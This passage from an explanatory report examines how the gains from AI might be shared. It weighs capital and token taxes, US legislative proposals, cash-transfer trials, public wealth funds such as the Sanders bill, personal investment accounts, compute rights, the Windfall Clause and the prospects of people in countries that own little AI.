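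While production still needs workers, a tax on capital can hurt them. Suppose savers require 5% a year after tax, machines lose 5% of their value each year, and capital earns a third of income. Firms then invest until the last machine earns 10% a year before depreciation. If the government takes half of the return after depreciation, the last machine has to earn 15%, so in the long run firms own about 46% less capital and pay is about 18% lower. Workers lose pay equal to about 12% of the original output, but the tax raises only about 9%, so they would be worse off even if they received all the revenue.

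The calculation assumes that savers never accept less than 5%. A tax on existing fortunes or rents would also do less damage. But the calculation supports Albrecht's main point about the next few decades. Trammell and Patel's argument becomes stronger as wages make up less of people's incomes, because a tax can't reduce wages much once they have almost disappeared.

Others prefer a consumption tax even then. In a note they added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid back in equal amounts, would not discourage saving in a fully automated economy. They still want a progressive tax because ownership, which brings political power, would otherwise keep concentrating.

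The blogger thezvi, in *Dos Capital*, thinks a very small tax would let everyone live extremely well if the economy became that rich. If output were ten times today's, 2% of it would equal a fifth of what the economy produces now. The disagreement is partly about aims, since 2% could end poverty but would hardly affect the gap between the richest and everyone else. *Dos Capital* also makes a more basic objection, that people may not control an economy run by far more capable AI, in which case neither property rights nor taxes would mean much.

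### What legislators have proposed

American politicians had put forward several taxes by September 2026, and all of those in the table were still proposals.

| Proposed by | Tax | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Reps. Casar, Foushee and Jacobs | 2% of token value or 3% of AI revenue, rising with unemployment | Jobs in construction, child care and elder care |
| Sen. Ron Wyden | Less generous tax treatment of AI data centres, plus a new excise tax | Partly help for displaced workers |
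| Sen. Elizabeth Warren | Taxes on data centres' energy use and on wealth, and a minimum corporate tax | Jobs, health care and education |
| Sen. Bernie Sanders | One-off 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies | A public fund |
| Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator | Token tax on commercial use | Apprenticeships |

Sanders' bill would collect the tax in shares, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). In theory, a one-off tax on existing wealth doesn't harm growth, because nobody can undo investments they have already made. But investors would wonder whether the government would do it again, which is why Korinek and Lockwood consider such a tax impractical.

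Governments have so far mostly favoured the industry. Ramzanali lists sales-tax exemptions and property-tax reductions for data centres among the policies that help pay for the AI boom. Outside the United States, France introduced a 3% tax in 2019, and Britain a 2% tax in 2020, on large technology firms' revenue from services such as online marketplaces. These resemble the revenue tax in the House bill, though they weren't designed for AI.

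The main political objection to taxing AI companies is that they would move abroad. Republican senator Mike Rounds told Roll Call, in *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), that a tax would slow development in the United States and push it elsewhere, perhaps to China. But Josh Hawley, also a Republican senator, called the idea of taxing the companies "not bad". Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation, a centre-right think tank, would stick to reforms that make sense whether or not AI destroys jobs. Broadening consumption taxes and closing loopholes for equipment would both qualify.

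The House bill ties its tax to unemployment to deal with the same uncertainty, so the tax would stay low if the feared job losses never came. But unemployment is a poor signal of who is gaining from AI. It rises in ordinary recessions, and it could stay low while displaced office workers took worse-paid jobs and income moved to owners. A tax that rose as labour's share of income fell would respond to the problem more directly, although statisticians keep revising that figure for years.

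## Should people receive cash, or a stake in what AI earns?

Cash would do more for people who lose pay in the next few years, because a government can send it as soon as they need it. A stake in companies would matter more if most income went to owners of capital, since the payments would grow with profits. The stakes now under discussion would pay each American adult between a few dollars and about $1,000 a year, which is too little to replace a salary.

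### Cash for everyone or only for some

A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, whatever they earn. Paying $1,000 a month to the 270 million adults in the United States would cost $3.2 trillion a year, or about a tenth of GDP. All US taxes raise about a quarter of GDP. Many better-paid people would in effect return the money through higher taxes, so the net cost would be smaller, but tax rates would still have to rise a lot.

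Targeted cash costs less because it goes only to people with low incomes, but they lose some of it when they earn more. Suppose the government pays $1,000 a month and takes back 50 cents for every dollar of earnings. Someone who goes from no work to a job that pays $20,000 a year loses $10,000 of the payment, so a year's work raises their income by only $10,000.

Some proposals would hold cash in reserve until AI causes serious job losses. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) describes one such plan, put forward by Bores, a New York state legislator. Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* lists three triggers: a sustained fall in the share of people working or looking for work, falling pay in affected industries, and fast productivity growth from AI without matching growth in jobs. The last trigger would require officials to show that AI caused the growth,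 which is as hard as showing that it caused a layoff.

In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) uses the unemployment rate as the main trigger for government action. At about 10%, the government would automatically extend unemployment benefits. It would also make monthly payments to people who had used up their benefits and to newcomers to the job market who had searched for some time without finding work. This would help the graduates whom wage insurance misses. If unemployment passed its historic highs, the options would include a basic income and a public fund, according to The Decoder. Anthropic warns that some of its early measures could do harm if job losses proved permanent, because they tie income to having a job.

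Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also suggested that companies might one day keep paying staff long after their work stops adding economic value (Fortune, 2026). That would help the employees of successful companies but not people who never got a job at one.

### What trials of cash have found

Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared the state with a weighted mix of other states that resembled it before the payments began. The share of Alaskans with jobs was about what the comparison predicted, and the share working part-time was 1.8 percentage points higher. A likely reason is that people spent the money locally, which created jobs and made up for those who chose to work less. But the dividend is usually only $1,000 to $2,000 a year, so the result is weak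 evidence about a payment large enough to live on.

OpenResearch, a nonprofit funded partly by OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, ran the largest US trial of bigger payments. From late 2020, it gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Results published in 2024 showed that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to have a job. Excluding the payments, their own income fell by about $1,500 a year, an eighth of what they received. They spent most of the extra time on leisure and did not move into better jobs.

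Recipients felt less stressed and had more secure access to food in the first year, but these gains had largely faded by the second. Their physical health did not measurably improve. Another US trial gave low-income mothers $333 a month from their child's birth. After four years, the children did no better on tests of language and thinking than those whose mothers received $20 a month.

Results published in 2025 from a German trial were better. The trial paid 122 people €1,200 a month for three years and compared them with about 1,600 others. Recipients kept working about 40 hours a week on average, saved much of the money, and reported better mental health and life satisfaction. But the sample was small, and all recipients were aged 21 to 40 and lived alone. Most already had steady jobs, so the money may have given them more freedom than it gave poorer Americans, who spent it on bills.

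In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly has been paying adults in some villages about $0.75 a day, in a study covering 295 villages. Some villages get the money for 12 years, while others got it for two years or as a single sum. After about two years, people were working no less overall, but many had left wage work to run small businesses. The long-term payments and the single sums helped these businesses more than the two-year payments did. A promise of steady income seems to let people plan, which is a reason to prefer a permanent payment to an emergency one.

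Shorter working hours are a drawback while employers need workers, but they would matter much less if AI had already taken over the work. None of these trials tested that, because all the recipients lived in economies where most other people still had jobs. The money also came from donors or the state, outside the experiment, so nobody in it faced the higher taxes that a national scheme would need.

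### How much a fund would pay

A public wealth fund owns shares on behalf of citizens and pays out part of their value each year. The dividend is

dividend per adult = value of the fund × payout rate / number of adults.

US shares are worth roughly $70 trillion. A fund that owned 10% of them and paid out 4% of its value each year would distribute $280 billion, or about $1,040 for each of 270 million adults. The fund would keep its value as long as its shares returned at least 4% a year after inflation.

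The stakes that politicians and companies are discussing vary widely in size. The table applies a 4% payout to each, first at June 2026 valuations and then assuming that share values grow tenfold.

| The fund owns | Value of the fund | Yearly dividend per adult | After tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $43 billion | $6 | $63 |
| 2% of a company worth $3 trillion | $60 billion | $9 | $89 |
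| 5% of the largest US AI companies | $700 billion | $104 | $1,040 |
| 10% of all US shares | $7 trillion | $1,040 | $10,400 |
| 50% of the largest US AI companies | $7 trillion | $1,040 | $10,400 |

The last row is Senator Bernie Sanders' plan. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* gives the same $7 trillion figure, but with a 5% payout to everyone, including children, which also comes to just over $1,000 each.

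Share values would grow tenfold in about ten years at 25% a year, or in 34 years at 7%. Even then, the annual dividend of $10,400 would not replace an office worker's salary. Paying every adult $40,000 a year would take a fund worth $270 trillion, which is nearly four times the value of all US shares today, or 39% of their value after tenfold growth. If the whole economy also grew tenfold, the dividend would still be less than 1% of output per adult, as it is now, and the owners of the other 90% of shares would have gained nine times as much as the fund.

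The two $7 trillion funds carry different risks. A fund that holds only AI companies pays well if those companies keep the gains from AI. If competition drives down the price of AI, the gains go to customers and to other firms, whose shares the fund does not own. OpenAI's proposed fund would avoid this problem by investing in both AI companies and the wider economy, according to The Decoder. Restrepo predicts that if AI could do all work, most income would go to owners of compute. In that case, the fund would need to own data centres and chips as well as software firms.

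Share prices could also fall. Valuations were historically high in August 2026, and earlier investment booms, such as those in canals, railways and internet firms, often ended in crashes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). If the fund lost half its value, the dividend would halve too, possibly in the same year that people were losing their jobs. Averaging the fund's value over several years would soften the fall, but the Sanders bill averages over only one year.

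### How a fund could get its shares

Companies could donate stakes. In April, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed a Public Wealth Fund, among other ideas that the company calls early and exploratory. OpenAI says the fund's returns "could be distributed directly to citizens" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Industry sources told Fortune to expect gifts of between 1% and 5% of a company. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes talks about a stake at the top of that range.

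A government can also ask for shares in exchange for help. According to the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, the Trump administration has taken stakes in more than a dozen companies, including Intel, by using the Defense Production Act and the CHIPS Act (which subsidises chip factories), and by turning government loans into shares. There is no comparable legal route yet for taking stakes in AI developers, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). The government could create one by taking shares as payment for public land, grid connections or research.

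Buying shares is simpler, but the government has to pay for them. If it borrowed $7 trillion at 4% and the shares returned 6%, only 2% would be left after interest, or about $520 per adult a year. Taxpayers would cover the losses in bad years.

Sanders would take the shares as a tax. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require each taxed company to create as many new shares as it already has and give them to the fund, which would then own half the company. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, AI chips, large AI models or advanced robots. A company with other businesses would have to split off its AI business, and only that business would owe the tax.

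The bill would repeat this tax whenever a company issued more shares, including shares it gives to staff, although Sanders' office describes it as a one-time tax. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and the fund owns half. The company sells $1 billion of new shares to build a data centre that is worth what it cost. The fund gets another $1 billion of shares for nothing, and the existing private owners' shares fall in value from $5 billion to $4.5 billion. Those owners would break even only if the data centre were worth $2 billion, so this part of the bill would tax new investment heavily.

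Companies could avoid the extra tax by borrowing or by reinvesting profits, which is easier for Microsoft than for a loss-making developer such as OpenAI, which expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Such losses also make the fund's dividend uncertain. Under the bill, payouts must not require the fund to sell its shares, so most of the cash would have to come from the companies' own dividends. To provide 5% of the fund's value, they would have to distribute $700 billion a year to all their shareholders. Otherwise, unless the fund chose to sell shares, Congress would have to find the money elsewhere.

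The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders might challenge the tax in court as unconstitutional. The tax would also halve the value of AI shares held in ordinary pensions, although a household with a small pension would soon get more from the dividend than it lost.

### What owning shares does to a government

A 10% stake resembles a tax, because it gives the public a tenth of whatever companies pay to shareholders. Higher taxes on profits could raise similar sums without transferring shares. But unlike a tax, shares gain value when investors expect future profits, even before companies earn any, and they come with votes.

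In the Sanders plan, seven commissioners would cast those votes and appoint company directors. The directors could put workers' welfare, public safety and the environment ahead of profit, even against the interests of other shareholders. That would give the public some control over how companies automate work. It would also reduce the profits that pay for the dividend, so the commissioners would have to choose between protecting jobs and paying people who have lost them.

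Voluntary stakes would create the opposite pressure, because a government that owned shares would gain financially from helping AI companies grow, as Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that developers want public shareholders partly to protect themselves from regulation and from their own struggle to make a profit. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* objects to any government role on company boards because it would give both officials and managers bad incentives.

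Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of these deals overlook their civic benefits. A fund could avoid much of the conflict by holding small, non-voting stakes in thousands of companies, but it would give up influence over AI.

### Accounts that people own themselves

Instead of one national fund, the government could give each person an investment account. Berggruen and Gardels, in *Universal Basic Capital*, call this kind of policy universal basic capital. According to Noema's *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI* (2026), its supporters call it pre-distribution because people own a share from the start instead of receiving part of other people's income afterwards.

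The US government is already paying $1,000 into an investment account, known as a Trump Account, for each American child born between 2025 and 2028. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would like to add shares in AI companies to these accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a national fund, according to reports cited by Fortune (2026). Anthropic wants to make the accounts permanent and extend them first to young adults and to workers in occupations exposed to AI. Account holders could withdraw money for retraining or moving house.

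Small accounts take decades to grow large. At 5% a year after inflation, $1,000 becomes about $2,400 after 18 years and $24,000 after 65. A translator who loses work five years from now would have less than $1,300. Returns could be much higher in an economy run largely by AI. At 20% a year, the account would reach about $26,600 after 18 years, but people who already own shares would earn the same returns on far more money. Anthropic accepts that the accounts can't make up for permanent job losses that happen soon.

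A person who owns an account can also lose it. In 1992, Russia gave every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies, and many people sold theirs cheaply to buyers who ended up controlling the companies. Someone who has lost a job has a strong reason to sell, and might do so just before AI companies become far more valuable. A rule against selling would prevent this, but would make the account much like a share in a national fund.

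### A right to compute

Sam Altman suggested in 2024 that people could receive a share of the computing capacity that runs a future AI model, to use, sell or give away. The phrase "right to compute" can describe this idea, but Montana's 2025 law of that name limits government restrictions on people's use of computers and doesn't give anyone computing capacity.

Such a slice would be worth roughly $1,000 a year if it were one hour a day on an H100 chip, at the $2.74 an hour that customers paid in October. Giving that to every US adult would occupy about 11 million H100s around the clock. Giving people computing time would cost the economy about as much as giving them cash, because owners can't rent out chips reserved for citizens. People who have no use for computing would be better off with cash unless they could sell their slice easily.

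In the long run, it would matter a great deal whether people had a right to a fixed amount of computing or a fixed percentage of it. In Restrepo's model, the price of computing settles at a constant level while the amount of it keeps growing. A right to one hour a day on a chip would then pay the same amount forever, even as the economy grew, while a right to a fixed percentage of all computing would grow with the economy, as shares would.

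### Promises to share extreme profits

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a voluntary version in *The Windfall Clause* in 2020. An AI company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they became enormous compared with the world economy. Signing early has a low expected cost because such profits are unlikely, and the company may gain goodwill with staff and governments.

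In the proposal's example schedule, a company gives nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. World output is about $120 trillion a year. A company with a profit of $120 billion, close to what the largest technology firms earn today, would owe nothing. A company with a profit of $2.4 trillion would owe $251 billion, most of it from the 20% band. That is about $30 for each person in the world if shared equally.

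None of the leading AI developers has announced such a clause. OpenAI came closest in 2019, when it capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first investors. Anything beyond the cap would have gone to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares, which have no cap on returns, and the nonprofit received about a quarter of them. The nonprofit may still end up very rich. But OpenAI dropped the cap before it had made a profit, which shows how weak a commitment can be when the company and its investors can renegotiate it.

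The Decoder reports that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth, and that the company says it is willing to pay its "fair share" if AI produces transformative profits. Neither statement obliges the company to pay a particular amount.

### Would the payments last?

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that governments might stop sharing the gains once they no longer needed workers. They compare this with states that live on oil, which can neglect their people's education, health and opinions because they don't depend on taxing people's work. If AI did most of the work, governments and companies would get their income from data centres, and workers could no longer pressure them by striking. Drago and Laine therefore doubt that a basic income would be enough, since it leaves people dependent on those who pay it. They would rather spread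 AI widely so that people stay economically useful, and strengthen democratic institutions before AI does most of the work.

One reply is that oil wealth does not inevitably undermine democracy. Norway became a stable democracy long before it found oil, and it now saves the money in a public fund. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over more than a century and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic, though Michael Ross finds such a link since the 1970s. Rich democracies also pay large pensions to people who no longer work, because pensioners vote.

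These replies give reason for hope in countries with strong institutions. They are less reassuring about a world where AI does all the work, because even an oil state needs soldiers, police and civil servants, who can refuse orders, and pensioners have working children who expect pensions of their own. Nobody can test the argument in advance, because no state has ever managed without its people's labour.

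Alaska's payments have shrunk without any such change. The state's constitution protects the money in its fund but not the dividend. The governor vetoed about half of the dividend in 2016, and the state's highest court ruled the next year that he could. Since then, the amount has depended on yearly bargaining over the state budget. It fell from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, according to figures in the U.S. Senate bill. Iran replaced fuel subsidies with monthly cash for nearly everyone in 2010. The payments were worth more than a quarter of a typical household's income, but the government then let inflation erode most of their value.

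The Sanders bill has the same weakness as Alaska's dividend. It would let Congress spend 5% of the fund each year on direct payments or on services such as health care and housing, so it does not guarantee anyone a cheque. Accounts in people's own names would be harder to take away, because a government would have to seize private property instead of passing a smaller budget. Whatever form the payments take, workers have more power to secure them now, while they receive about half of national income, than they would after losing most of it.

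### People in countries that own little AI

Most of these plans would pay only Americans. Some would take money from people abroad, because foreign pension funds own part of the US companies that would have to issue new shares. If the $350 billion a year from Sanders' fund went to everyone in the world, each person would get about $43.

A country with no large AI companies can't tax their shares. It could buy shares instead, as Norway does with its oil money, but poor countries have little to invest. If a country with an average income of $2,000 a person put a tenth of one year's income into AI shares, a 4% payout would give each person $8 a year, or $80 after tenfold growth. Richer countries have been cautious. Britain's new fund for investing in AI start-ups has £500 million, according to the Congressional Research Service, or about £7 for each person in the country. It is meant to build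 an industry, not to pay citizens.

Such a country could also charge value-added tax on AI services bought from abroad. If people spent 2% of their income on these services and the rate were 16%, the tax would raise about $6 a person. Countries that sell desk work to foreigners, such as India and the Philippines, could lose much more in wages than they gained from the tax. Money that once paid a call centre worker would go to a foreign AI developer, whose profits the worker's government mostly can't tax.

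People in these countries might gain more from cheap AI than from any dividend, for instance through medical advice or teaching they could not otherwise afford. That depends on companies competing on price or publishing models that anyone can run, and cheap AI would still not pay for food or rent.

Direct transfers from richer countries could do much more. The $251 billion in the Windfall Clause example would come to about $310 a year for each of the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty, slightly more than GiveDirectly pays in Kenya. Reaching them is a separate problem, since only 52% of the world's people have any social protection, according to an estimate Anthropic cites. GiveDirectly gets around this by sending money to mobile phones.

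According to The Decoder, OpenAI writes that the solutions must ultimately be global, but the fund it proposes is for the citizens of one country. No government has proposed giving foreigners a share of its AI companies. Voters have rarely supported large payments abroad, and AI companies would have more reason to offer payments at home, where the government can regulate the companies. Without an international agreement, people in countries that own little AI would have to rely on cheaper services, their own countries' taxes and whatever richer countries chose to give.
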